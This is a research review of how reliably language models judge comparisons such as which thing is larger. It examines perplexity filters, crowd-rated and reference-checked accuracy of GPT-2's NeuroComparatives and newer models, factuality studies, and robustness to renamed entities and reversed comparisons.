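Negation made the task harder. Lee and colleagues added a negated version of every COVID-19 claim, such as "5g does not help covid-19 spread", which reversed the correct answer. With a cutoff based on only two examples, the smallest GPT-2's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%. This result is more relevant to comparisons because a negated claim has the same topic and nearly the same words as the original, just as a "larger" sentence does with its "smaller" counterpart.

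Newer models do somewhat better. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on short true and false statements in eight languages. A random true statement had lower perplexity than a random false one about 72% of the time in English and 56% of the time in Hindi. So perplexity carries some information about truth, at least in languages with plenty of training text, but a filter based on it would throw out many true statements and keep many false ones.

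Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why a cutoff works badly for a related problem, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They argue that a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how likely people are to express its message. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" because people rarely write about more than one moon. A test on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this account.

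Likewise, a language model can give a false sentence about a popular subject a higher probability than a true one about an obscure subject. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which wording alone has this effect. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

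*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model of the usual type predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is right. The proof concerns predicting sequences of symbols, and it doesn't show how often such cases occur among ordinary sentences.

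### Isolating the claim

A better approach is to compare sentences that differ only in what they claim. *IIE-NLP-NUT at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) reports a simple version, in which a model scores two statements and the less likely one is labeled as against common sense. Without training on the task, the larger RoBERTa was right 79.5% of the time. For a comparison, the natural choice of second sentence is its reverse, made by changing "larger" to "smaller" or swapping the two names.

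Swapping only "larger" and "smaller" is not enough, because "larger" may be more likely after any pair of names. The table gives made-up probabilities for a model where this is the case.

| Start of the sentence | "larger" | "smaller" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared to France, Brazil is | 0.060 | 0.040 | 1.50 |
| Compared to Brazil, France is | 0.048 | 0.040 | 1.20 |
| Compared to the first country, the second is | 0.054 | 0.040 | 1.35 |

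"Larger" scores better in every row, so the uncorrected ratios imply both that Brazil is larger than France and that France is larger than Brazil. Dividing the first ratio by the second removes the general preference for "larger" and gives 1.25 in favour of Brazil. Dividing each ratio by that of the neutral sentence in the last row instead gives 1.11 for Brazil and 0.89 for France, so both orders indicate that Brazil is larger.

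Dividing by a neutral sentence is a version of the correction that Holtzman and colleagues proposed for multiple-choice questions. They score an answer y to a question x by

P(y | x) / P(y | neutral prompt),

where the neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". The score measures how much more likely the question makes the answer, and discounts answers that are likely anyway. Their main concern was that different wordings of one idea share out its probability. "Whirlpool bath" may be the right option for someone who wants to get into water, but "bathtub" takes most of the probability and isn't on the list. Similarly, "bigger" takes probability away from "larger".

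For GPT-2 XL, this correction gave the best or joint-best result on 80% of the datasets tested. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions. On an easier set, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%, apparently because many of the right answers were stock phrases, so the probability of the words alone was a useful clue.

Holtzman and colleagues also scored the same words after different openings. They measured how likely "the bar closed" is after "it was 3 AM" and after "it was crowded", rather than how likely each explanation is after "The bar closed because". GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 69% to 73%. The equivalent in the table above is to compare the scores down the "larger" column, where Brazil is again higher, at 0.060 to 0.048.

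*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings cannot change the model's choice if all other wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the first row of the table, the gap is 0.02 and other words have 0.90 of the probability, so competition could easily change the result. If "larger" had 0.70 and "smaller" had 0.10, the gap would be 0.60 and other words would have only 0.20, so competition could not change the result.

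Srey and colleagues apply a contrast to whole statements. They take a statement's log probability after an introduction describing factual statements and subtract its log probability after one describing non-factual statements. A rare name lowers both, so most of its effect cancels. In English, this raised the chance of ranking a true statement above a false one from 72% to 78%. Asking the model whether the statement was true, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", gave 74%. Averaged over all eight languages, though, asking the model did slightly better than the contrast.

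Perplexity can mislead even when two texts are well matched. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examined which words produce the difference in perplexity between texts that differ in only a few places. The decisive words had more influence than the others but never accounted for the whole difference, and in two tests of grammar they explained at most half of it. The final full stop accounted for some of the rest. For comparisons, an easy precaution is to score only the word "larger" or "smaller".

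A low score also doesn't show what is wrong with a sentence. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared ordinary sentences with ungrammatical ones, rare ones, and ones that were odd in meaning or use. In eight models, probability did not reliably distinguish the ungrammatical sentences from the rest. A comparison could likewise score lower than its twin because it is false or because people seldom phrase it that way. A grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical twin can share a message, as Hu and colleagues require, but a comparison with "larger" and its twin with "smaller" make opposite claims, and people may write one of them more often for reasons unrelated to truth.

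None of these corrections removes the effect of fame either. A model that relies on how often countries are mentioned will favour France over Brazil in both orders. Dividing by a neutral sentence won't remove that preference, because it depends on the names themselves.

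## How many of the generated comparisons are true?

Howard and colleagues asked people to judge GPT-2's comparisons, because perplexity can't show whether they are true. Crowd workers accepted 76.9% of a sample from the full collection, and 90.1% when the researchers kept only the fifth that the discriminator scored best. But when the researchers checked GPT-2's statements against known sizes, weights and speeds, only about two thirds were right, and guessing would get about half right. The workers' acceptance therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether a comparison is true.

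### What people accepted

The researchers sampled 500 statements from each source and had three workers judge each statement on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid workers seven cents per answer. Workers could label a statement true, false, invalid (incoherent or not a comparison), too vague, too subjective or too unfamiliar to judge. The acceptance rate is the share of statements that a majority labelled true, excluding statements with no majority label and those that most workers found too unfamiliar.

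| Source | Accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the contradiction filter | 69.1% |
| GPT-2, full collection | 76.9% |
| GPT-2, discriminator's top half | 84.4% |
| GPT-2, discriminator's top fifth | 90.1% |
| InstructGPT, unfiltered | 72.7% |
| ChatGPT, unfiltered | 86.2% |
| GPT-4, unfiltered | 89.4% |
| WebChild | 58.1% |
| ATOMIC | 89.6% |
| ConceptNet | 91.8% |

With samples of 500, each rate is uncertain by three or four percentage points either way. The table therefore can't show whether GPT-2's best fifth is really better than GPT-4's unfiltered output.

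A statement counts as rejected if most workers found it too vague or too subjective, so some of the 23.1% of GPT-2's statements that failed may be true, and others may be too vague to be false. The researchers don't report how often workers gave each reason, so we can't tell how many statements are false.

The contradiction filter raised acceptance by 7.8 points. A majority vote helps only when the majority is right, so this is some evidence that GPT-2 tends to get the direction of a comparison right. But incoherent sentences may also be more likely to conflict with the rest, so part of the gain may come from removing them.

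Subjective comparisons and awkward wording may partly explain why WebChild scored only 58.1%, even though it collects things that people actually wrote. Its most common relation is "better", at over 12% of the total, and the instructions gave workers "Compared to french toast, pancakes are better" as an example of a statement too subjective to judge. The researchers also rewrote WebChild's entries to fit their own template, which produced stiff sentences, such as one saying that planes "were cooler" than helicopters. Tandon and colleagues had reported 83% precision for their comparisons, based on 300 examples, but they were mainly testing whether their program chose the right dictionary sense of each word. They also wanted to record general opinion, and one of their sample entries says that marijuana is more dangerous than alcohol, which many raters would refuse to call true or false.

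ConceptNet and ATOMIC are collections of everyday facts that contain no explicit comparisons, so Howard and colleagues derived some. For example, ATOMIC lists brains as a part of human bodies, from which they derived "Compared to brains, human bodies are larger". A whole is larger than its parts, so nearly all statements of this kind should be true, yet workers rejected 8% to 10% of them. Wrong or odd entries in the original collections may explain some of the rejections. Still, if workers accept only about 90% of statements that are nearly always true, a perfectly accurate source might not score much higher.

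GPT-4 may already be close to that ceiling. Filtering its output left the acceptance rate about the same, at 89.0%, while filtering InstructGPT's output raised the rate from 72.7% to 83.8%. Either GPT-4 produced few faulty statements for the filters to remove, or the remaining rejections had more to do with the workers than with the statements.

### Comparing the statements with known answers

Howard and colleagues also used two sets of comparisons with known answers. The first, which they call Elephant, is the set that Bagherinezhad and colleagues made to test their own size estimates. It has 486 pairs drawn from 41 kinds of object. Annotators said which of two objects was bigger or chose "not obvious", and the researchers kept only pairs on which people agreed. They then added pairs that followed logically. For example, if a tree is bigger than a sofa and a sofa is bigger than a cat, then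 a tree is bigger than a cat. These are about the easiest size comparisons possible, because the set leaves out unclear ones, such as whether a bird is bigger than a microscope.

The second set, Verb Physics, covers speed, length and weight, as well as some stranger comparisons. Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, looked at 100 examples from the original version and found that 47% made no sense, such as whether a friend is stronger than a bed. They had three people relabel the data and dropped the 59.5% where the things were not comparable or the annotators disagreed. Howard and colleagues used the 2,964 comparisons that remained.

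The table shows how often the generated statements, all of which had passed the discriminator, agreed with these answers. Models chose their own attributes and often wrote about something other than size, so the number of comparisons each model covered is in brackets.

| Model | Elephant | Verb Physics | Elephant, corrected for chance | Verb Physics, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, top fifth | 66.7% (205) | 66.7% (869) | 33% | 33% |
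| LLaMA-2 7B | 90.2% (132) | 71.2% (760) | 80% | 42% |
| InstructGPT | 76.8% (250) | 76.2% (1,106) | 54% | 52% |
| ChatGPT | 97.9% (189) | 88.2% (1,090) | 96% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% (226) | 93.3% (1,351) | 97% | 87% |

The correction is needed because a comparison has only two directions, so guessing is right half the time. It measures how far a model has got from guessing to perfection:

(accuracy − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5).

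GPT-2's accuracy is 0.167 above chance, which is one third of the possible 0.5. A model that had the answer stored for a third of the pairs and guessed at random on the others would get the same score, since 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. But GPT-2 may work differently, because a model that applied a mediocre shortcut to every pair could also be right two thirds of the time.

With 205 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6.5 points, so GPT-2's score on Elephant is clearly above chance and clearly below 90%. A 50% baseline may be too low for Verb Physics, because Elazar and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scored 54% on one part of the data and 57% on another. If the baseline is 57%, GPT-2's score is less than a quarter of the way from there to 100%.

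GPT-2 also compares poorly with much simpler methods. Searching the web for phrases such as "[object] is * [unit] tall" and comparing the numbers got 63.4% of the Elephant pairs right in Bagherinezhad and colleagues' tests. Elazar and colleagues did much better by collecting every measurement that appeared near a noun on billions of web pages and comparing the medians. This got 87.7% on Elephant and up to 80% on the test portion of Verb Physics. It still makes mistakes, such as ranking alfalfa as heavier than a watermelon because people usually write about alfalfa by the harvested ton. The comparison with GPT-2 is rough, because these methods were tested on all the pairs and GPT-2 only on those it happened to write about. But it suggests that the web contained much better evidence about size than GPT-2 used.

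### Why workers accepted so much

GPT-2's best fifth does at least as well as GPT-4 on acceptance but far worse against the reference answers. This may be partly because the two measures cover different statements. Most of the collection is not about size, weight or speed, and GPT-2 could be better at other attributes. If a tenth of the statements were about these physical quantities and a third of those were wrong, they would lower overall acceptance by only about three points. So 90.1% acceptance and 66.7% agreement with the reference answers could both be accurate, but GPT-2 would have to be much better at comparing things like price and convenience than at comparing sizes.

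I would expect the pairs in the collection to be harder than the reference pairs, however.

Elazar and colleagues built a third test set that compares things within a category, such as one animal with another. They found the pairs with CategoryBuilder, the program that also supplied many of the entities in NeuroComparatives. Their method was only 62% accurate on this set, where always giving the most common answer is about 50% accurate. Annotators also agreed less often. If GPT-2 has similar trouble with things of the same kind, its size claims within the collection may be less accurate than 66.7%.

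The instructions also encouraged workers to guess. Workers could choose "too unfamiliar to judge", but were told to answer anyway if they could do so "based on likelihood". A worker who has never bought a food processor can still find it plausible that one costs more than a blender. GPT-2 writes what is likely to appear in text, so workers who judge by what sounds likely may well share its mistakes.

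Having three workers vote doesn't solve this. Suppose a false statement sounds so plausible that each worker has a 70% chance of accepting it. A majority will then accept it 78% of the time. Voting removes mistakes that workers make independently, but makes a shared tendency slightly stronger.

Even sincere and well-informed workers can disagree about what is typical. Elazar and colleagues asked annotators whether various price ranges were realistic. Annotators in India agreed with the web-based estimates 58% of the time, compared with 76% for American annotators. The Indian annotators said a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, while all the American ones said it could. Such disagreement matters for NeuroComparatives because "more expensive" is its most common comparison.

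Dropping disputed and unfamiliar statements probably raised the acceptance rate further, because a model is most likely to be wrong about these. Howard and colleagues do not say how many they dropped. If they dropped 50 out of 500, an acceptance rate of 90.1% would mean that workers accepted only 81% of the original sample.

The discriminator has a more direct advantage, because it learned from workers' labels and the researchers then evaluated it with more labels collected under the same instructions. This is a fair test of whether it can predict what workers will accept. But if workers tend to accept certain kinds of plausible falsehoods, the discriminator learns to keep them, and the final evaluation counts them as successes.

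Weak claims, such as those with "often" or "may", are more likely to pass every stage, because workers have little reason to reject them and the discriminator is less likely to remove them. The reference data is a stricter test, because it records only which of the two things is typically larger, heavier or faster.

### Problems with the reference checks

The reference checks also have faults. For Elephant, Howard and colleagues used string matching to find statements about size. A simple match on "larger" would also catch a claim that one animal has larger litters than another, which could be true even if the animal itself is smaller. Marking such claims false would make GPT-2 seem less accurate than it is. It would also lower GPT-4's score, but GPT-4 still scored 98.7%, so either the problem is rare or GPT-4 seldom writes such sentences.

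The Verb Physics check used two more language models. Given several worked examples, Falcon-40B sorted statements into those about speed, length, weight or something else. One example classifies "Compared to dresses, purses can typically hold more goods" as a statement about length. With examples like this, Falcon probably let through some statements unrelated to the reference answer.

A second model, BART, then had to decide which way each remaining statement pointed:

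1. It read the generated statement and estimated how strongly it implied "A is longer than B" and "A is shorter than B".
2. The researchers took the more strongly implied sentence as the statement's meaning and compared it with the reference answer.
3. They repeated the test in the other direction, starting from the reference answer and asking whether it implied the generated statement or its reverse.
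4. They counted the statement as correct if it passed either test.

Giving each statement two chances to pass inflates the score. Suppose that BART makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently in each test. A correct statement then fails only if BART is wrong both times (1%), but a wrong statement passes if BART is wrong even once (19%). If a is the true accuracy, the measured accuracy is 0.99a + 0.19(1 − a), so a score of 66.7% would mean a true accuracy of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

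Statements that aren't about length are a worse problem, because BART still has to choose a direction for them. If the two tests were independent, these statements would pass at least one of them 75% of the time, which is more often than GPT-2's statements did. The tests are probably far from independent, because they use the same model on the same words. But the size of the error is unknown, and for Verb Physics it mostly favours GPT-2. The Elephant result is better evidence because it doesn't depend on BART.

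### Training another model on the comparisons

Howard and colleagues also tested whether their data could teach another model to answer comparison questions. They took 656 statements that all three workers had labelled true and turned them into questions such as "Which of the following can be considered healthier?", with graham crackers and kiwifruits as the options. LLaMA-2 7B answered these after seeing five examples, both with and without fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of data).

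| Fine-tuning data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| 50,000 comparisons from WebChild | 79.0% |
| 50,000 comparisons from GPT-2's top fifth | 91.0% |
| The same, plus 17,000 from ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 92.7% |
| GPT-2's comparisons, reversed | 14.6% |

The researchers take the fall to 14.6% as a sign of the data's quality. The fall does show that the direction of the training statements matters. If LLaMA had learned only how to answer this type of question, reversing the statements would not have pushed its score so far below 50%.

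It is less clear what LLaMA learned. It may already have stored the fact that kiwifruits are healthier than graham crackers, and the reversed data may have taught it to output the opposite. It may also have learned new information about particular entities. None of the test pairs appeared in the training data, but an entity from a test pair could appear there paired with something else.

A model could produce the same pattern with a shortcut, by picking whichever name comes later in the alphabet. In the template "Compared to X, Y", the statement is always about Y, so Y is always the right answer to the question made from it. The names are nearly always in alphabetical order, as with graham crackers and kiwifruits, so the shortcut would usually work even if someone shuffled the options. Reversed training would teach the model to pick the earlier name instead. LLaMA probably didn't rely on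 this shortcut alone, but the researchers report no test that would rule it out. They could check by separately scoring the questions whose right answer comes earlier in the alphabet.

Workers accepted only 58.1% of WebChild's statements, yet training on them produced a gain of 18 points, compared with 30 from GPT-2's data. This also suggests that a good deal of the improvement has little to do with whether the training statements are true. Much of it may come from practice with the question format.

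The test questions came from statements that workers had unanimously accepted, so the test also can't detect mistakes that GPT-2 and the workers share. A model trained on the collection could score 91% by learning what sort of comparison the collection contains. LLaMA answered the questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 some of GPT-2's comparisons as background, and its accuracy at choosing the best concept for an entity in a sentence rose from 40.9% to 42.8%. This suggests that the comparisons contain some useful information, or at least do no harm.

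### Facts in general from current models

Most of the recent measurements cover facts in general, such as where someone was born, rather than comparisons. The one most similar to NeuroComparatives is *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), which asked 20 models to list everything they knew about 500 random Wikipedia subjects and tested a sample of the resulting statements. For each statement, a program retrieved the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia and other web pages, and another language model judged whether the passages supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither.

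| Model | Supported | Left open | Contradicted | Facts per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.6% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 16 |

A fact that the passages neither support nor contradict may still be true, so if the judge is right about the rest, between 84% and 93% of GPT-5.4's facts are true. The judge is fairly strict. It accepted 91.5% of facts taken from Wikipedia and only 2.2% of false facts made by swapping in details from another subject. It agreed with human judgements 84% of the time on a sample of 100 facts.

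These percentages cannot be set directly against the ones for comparisons. An invented birth date is almost never right by luck, so 84% accuracy on facts means that the model had real information about most of them. On comparisons, where a guess is right half the time, 84% accuracy would be 68% after correcting for chance.

The table also shows how much a model's record depends on what it leaves out. GPT-5 Nano, one of the smaller models, has the best record because it gives only about four facts per subject. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 listed about twice as many facts, and the supported share fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off between two newer Claude models. Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong answers.

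Giordano and Razniewski also asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes". GPT-5.4 made 213 claims about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout described 91. NeuroComparatives required GPT-2 to produce five statements about every pair, with no option to decline, so some of GPT-2's errors may come as much from the procedure as from the model.

Across nine OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, the supported share stayed between 75% and 88%. Newer models could mostly reproduce more of the reference material, but the facts they generated were not dramatically more reliable. The study does not include the newest models of late 2026, which may do better.

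Smaller models make many more mistakes. *MUCH* (2025) tested four open models in several languages and found at least one false claim in 60.4% of their answers. On average, about half of the claims in those answers were false, which works out to roughly 30% across all answers.

Models that can search the web do better, though their accuracy is weak evidence of what they have stored. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

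### Comparisons from current models

There seems to be no recent figure for how many of the comparisons that current models freely write are true. The closest figures are 98.7% and 93.3% for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. They suggest that models now have little trouble with easy physical comparisons, but they are weak evidence about close or obscure ones. Lehmann and colleagues avoid the problems of human rating by asking models direct questions and checking the answers against numerical values in Wikidata. They compare each entity with one from the upper half of the range and one from the lower half, so that an entity can't always be the right answer just because it is large.

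Shopping is the most common setting for newer tests, but comparisons there are harder to mark. *Flippi* (2025), which describes a shopping assistant, uses GPT-4 to check generated product comparisons against the specifications. It judges each attribute separately, and treats a comparison's accuracy and its relevance to the customer as separate questions. NeuroComparatives' acceptance rate would be easier to interpret if that paper had separated truth from vagueness in the same way. However, GPT-4 is itself a language model and can make mistakes when checking.

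*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower scores on shopping tasks written by experts: 17.76% for GPT-5.2 and 15.82% for Gemini 3 Pro. But these tasks involve finding products that meet many conditions and writing reports about them, so a model could fail them even if it could compare any two products correctly.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) checked whether seven models recommended cars with the transmission or drivetrain that the customer had asked for. Only 390 of the 3,129 answers could be verified, and 34 of those (8.7%) violated the customer's request. GPT-5 had no confirmed violations and 80 confirmed successes, while Mistral-14B had 17 violations and 18 successes. The study tested whether a car has a feature, not whether one car has more of something than another.

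In a second experiment, Hallak and colleagues asked six models to compare two cars directly. They showed each model one car it had recommended earlier and one that people had suggested online, and asked which suited the customer better. They asked twice, swapping the order of the cars. In 94 of 367 trials (25.6%), Llama-8B chose whichever car was listed first both times. Nobody knows which car was better in these trials, but if one was, one of the two answers in each trial must have been wrong. That would make at least 12.8% of all Llama-8B's answers wrong.

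## Does the ability survive new numbers, names and wording?

A model that has stored the fact that Brazil is larger than France should also answer correctly when asked whether France is smaller than Brazil, or when Brazil is called "the Federative Republic of Brazil". A model that has only learned which words tend to go together may fail when the words change, so researchers change the numbers, names or wording of a comparison and check whether the model still answers correctly.

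To compare two things, a model needs a rule (what "larger than" means) and values (how large the two things are). Some tests state the values in the question, so they test only the rule. In others, the model has to supply the values itself, so a wrong answer could come from an error in the rule or in the values.

### Ages and birth years

In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) ran an early set of these tests on BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. In the age task, a sentence gave the ages of a person and a speaker, and the model had to choose whether the person was "younger" or "older". Without any training on the task, the large RoBERTa chose correctly 98% of the time. The large BERT, which has the same architecture but trained on about a tenth as much text, got 50%, no better than guessing.

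The researchers then changed the sentence to one about birth years, and also put each kind of number into the wrong sentence.

| Sentence | Numbers | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Compares ages | Typical ages | 98% correct |
| Compares birth years | Typical birth years | 76% correct |
| Compares birth years | Typical ages | 12% correct |
| Compares ages | Typical birth years | Always "older" |

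Someone born in the year 21 is older than someone born in the year 35, but RoBERTa usually chose "younger", as if the numbers were ages. It scored 12%, while random guessing would have scored about 50%, so it ranked the numbers fairly consistently but in the wrong direction.

RoBERTa had learned more than a list of sentences, since it could handle many pairs of ages and usually reversed its answer for real birth years. But it seems to have chosen the direction from the appearance of the numbers rather than the meaning of the sentence. Talmor and colleagues also report that it compared ages between 15 and 105 almost perfectly but failed outside that range. When they listed three ages and asked whether the first, second or third person was oldest, it was right 29% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

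### Removing the language

Talmor and colleagues also trained the models on up to 4,000 examples of each task. To find out whether a good score came from this practice or from the original training, they repeated the experiment with two damaged versions of the sentences:

- In one, they deleted everything except the two ages and the blank. The model had to learn to answer "blah" for "older" and "ya" for "younger".
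- In the other, they kept the sentence but replaced key words, such as "age" and "than", with nonsense words.

If a model learns the task just as quickly when the language is removed or nonsense words are added, it is making little use of the English it learned earlier. On an average that gives more weight to small training sets, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 51 points without the language and by 31 with the nonsense words. A BERT variant trained to predict whole hidden words lost only 15 and 13 points. It reached 100% on the original task, so it probably learned much of the task from the examples. The ordinary large BERT lost almost nothing, but its accuracy on the original task had stayed close to 50%, so it had little room to fall.

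These controls are good evidence that RoBERTa's ability came from its original training. They are weaker evidence that it understood the comparison, because a model that relied on familiar word patterns would also do worse without the familiar words.

### Sizes of objects

In the object task, the model had to choose "larger" or "smaller" to complete a sentence comparing the sizes of two things. The sentence didn't give the sizes, so the task tested whether the model knew them as well as the rule for comparing them. The researchers took the correct answers from web measurements collected by Elazar and colleagues, and fixed errors by hand. They used 127 animals for training and 35 other objects for testing.

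RoBERTa-large scored 84% without training and up to 91% with it. The other models scored 50% to 56% without training and 66% to 81% with it. A baseline with word vectors but no other language training rose from 46% to 74%. Word vectors largely reflect co-occurrence, so co-occurrence alone seems to carry a fair amount of information about size. Removing the language lowered RoBERTa's score by 26 points and nonsense words lowered it by 22, while no other model lost more than nine.

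Talmor and colleagues list RoBERTa's untrained answers for eight objects, from smallest to largest: nail, pen, laptop, table, house, airplane, city and sun. These make 28 pairs, or 56 questions if each pair appears in both orders. RoBERTa got nine questions wrong, each from a different pair:

- pen and nail
- laptop and table
- table and airplane
- house and airplane
- airplane and city
- the sun with the table, the house, the airplane and the city.

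RoBERTa got 47 of the 56 questions right (84%), but it got both orders right in only 19 of the 28 pairs (68%). Guessing would get both orders right in 25% of pairs. In the other nine pairs, RoBERTa gave the same word in both orders. For example, it answered that a city is larger than the sun and that the sun is larger than a city. One answer in each of these pairs had to be right, which added nine correct answers to its score.

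Five of the nine pairs are neighbours in the size order, as one would expect if the model's values were imprecise. The house and airplane pair is also debatable, since many small planes are smaller than a house. The mistakes about the sun are harder to explain this way, because the sun is vastly larger than even a city, its neighbour in the list. Perhaps "larger" often comes before "than the sun" in texts about stars. Eight of the nine wrong answers were "larger", so a general preference for that word may also be responsible.

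### GPT-2 on the same tasks

BERT and RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of a blank to fill it, but GPT-2 can use only the words before it. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) therefore completed each sentence with each of the two possible answers and took the version to which GPT-2 gave the higher probability as its choice. They tested 29 models without training them on the tasks.

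| Model | Ages | Object sizes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| BERT-large | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.6% | 87.4% |
| T5-XL | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| Always the commonest answer | 50.6% | 50.6% |

GPT-2 XL, which generated the NeuroComparatives collection, scored close to chance on both tasks. T5-XL, a Google model with 2.8 billion parameters, did very well, so at least one model of the period could do them.

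GPT-2 large's 69.6% on ages is less impressive than it looks. For all the GPT-2 models except the smallest, accuracy fell from about 80% on ages 10 to 20 to about 20% on ages 30 to 40. The original test used ages from 15 to 38. If Lialin and colleagues used the same range and grouped the results by the first person's age, a model that always answered "younger" would be right about 89% of the time for ages 15 to 20 and 17% for ages 30 to 38. GPT-2 may have been doing something close to this, perhaps because teenagers are often described as young.

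GPT-2 XL's filtered statements in NeuroComparatives did better on easy size comparisons, at 66.7%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-2 generated its own statements about each pair in NeuroComparatives, whereas here it had to answer every question in a fixed wording.

### New names for the same thing

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can recall a fact about an entity when the question uses a different name for it. They collected alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from "NYT" to "The New York Times", for example. They asked about single facts, such as a person's occupation or place of birth, but comparing entities requires the same kind of recall.

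The open model Pythia-12B correctly answered "DJ" when asked for the musician David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test of 14,489 pairs of questions, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of cases. That figure includes many facts the model got wrong under both names. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly with the usual name, it got about 40% wrong with the alternative.

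Across 13 models, spelling changes hurt performance much less than aliases and abbreviations did. In some cases, a model answered correctly only when given the less common name. Pythia got 608 questions right with the alternative name that it got wrong with the standard one. A test that used only the name "José García Castro" would therefore miss what Pythia could answer about the footballer when he was called "Pepillo II".

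However, models share some information across an entity's names. For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each entity appeared in the training data under any name. This total predicted accuracy even after they controlled for how common the name in the question was. The relationship was weak (a partial correlation of 0.14 for Pythia-12B), but it suggests that text using one name helps a model answer questions that use another.

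A model may also fail because it doesn't know that two names belong to the same thing. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names matched, it recognised only 33% of the true matches. A model that has stored Brazil's area could still fail a comparison because it doesn't recognise an unusual name for Brazil. Anyone using new names to test comparisons should first check that the model can match them to the old ones.

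### Reversing the comparison

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) ran the most direct test of whether "A is larger than B" carries over to "B is smaller than A". In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, they asked BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to choose "larger" or "smaller" for pairs of countries and planets in both orders. They report the results of whichever model was more consistent.

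For countries, the answers agreed in 54 cases (35%) and conflicted in 99. For planets, they agreed in 9 (20%) and conflicted in 36. Random answers would agree half the time, so these lower rates suggest that the model tended to repeat the same word whichever name came first. Of the 54 consistent answers about countries, only 23 were correct, which is about what guessing would give.

Kassner and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch on made-up facts containing pairs of opposite relations, like "larger than" and "smaller than". It correctly completed 87% of the reversed facts held back from training. But it also ignored the order of the names, so a model that has learned "A is larger than B" in this way, for example, also accepts "B is larger than A". When the researchers added facts showing that order mattered, accuracy on the held-back facts fell to 17%. They suggest that models easily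 learn to ignore order but have difficulty learning when it matters, though they note that much larger training sets might change this.

Swapping the names in a sentence can also change a model's answer when one person is much more famous than the other. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 whether one person was married to another, using only real couples. When one partner's name appeared at least 100,000 times in a large collection of training text and the other's at most 1,000 times, the model answered "yes" 70.9% of the time with the famous partner first and 45.0% with the famous partner second. When both were famous, the order made no significant difference (66.6% and 67.3%).

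Since every couple was real, "yes" was always the right answer. The gap could therefore come partly from a greater tendency to answer "yes" when a famous name comes first, and questions about false couples would help measure this effect. Whatever the cause, reversing a comparison between a famous country and an obscure one also changes whether the famous name comes first, which could affect the answer.

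Newer models are much better at applying the rule when the question contains the facts. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two at the ends. They then reworded some statements as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled them. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 99.9% of the original questions and 99.4% of the changed ones correctly, for lines of up to 1,024 people. Without reasoning, it got 77.1% and 82.6%. With 2,048 people and a different presentation, its accuracy at high effort fell to 94.0% and 65.0%.

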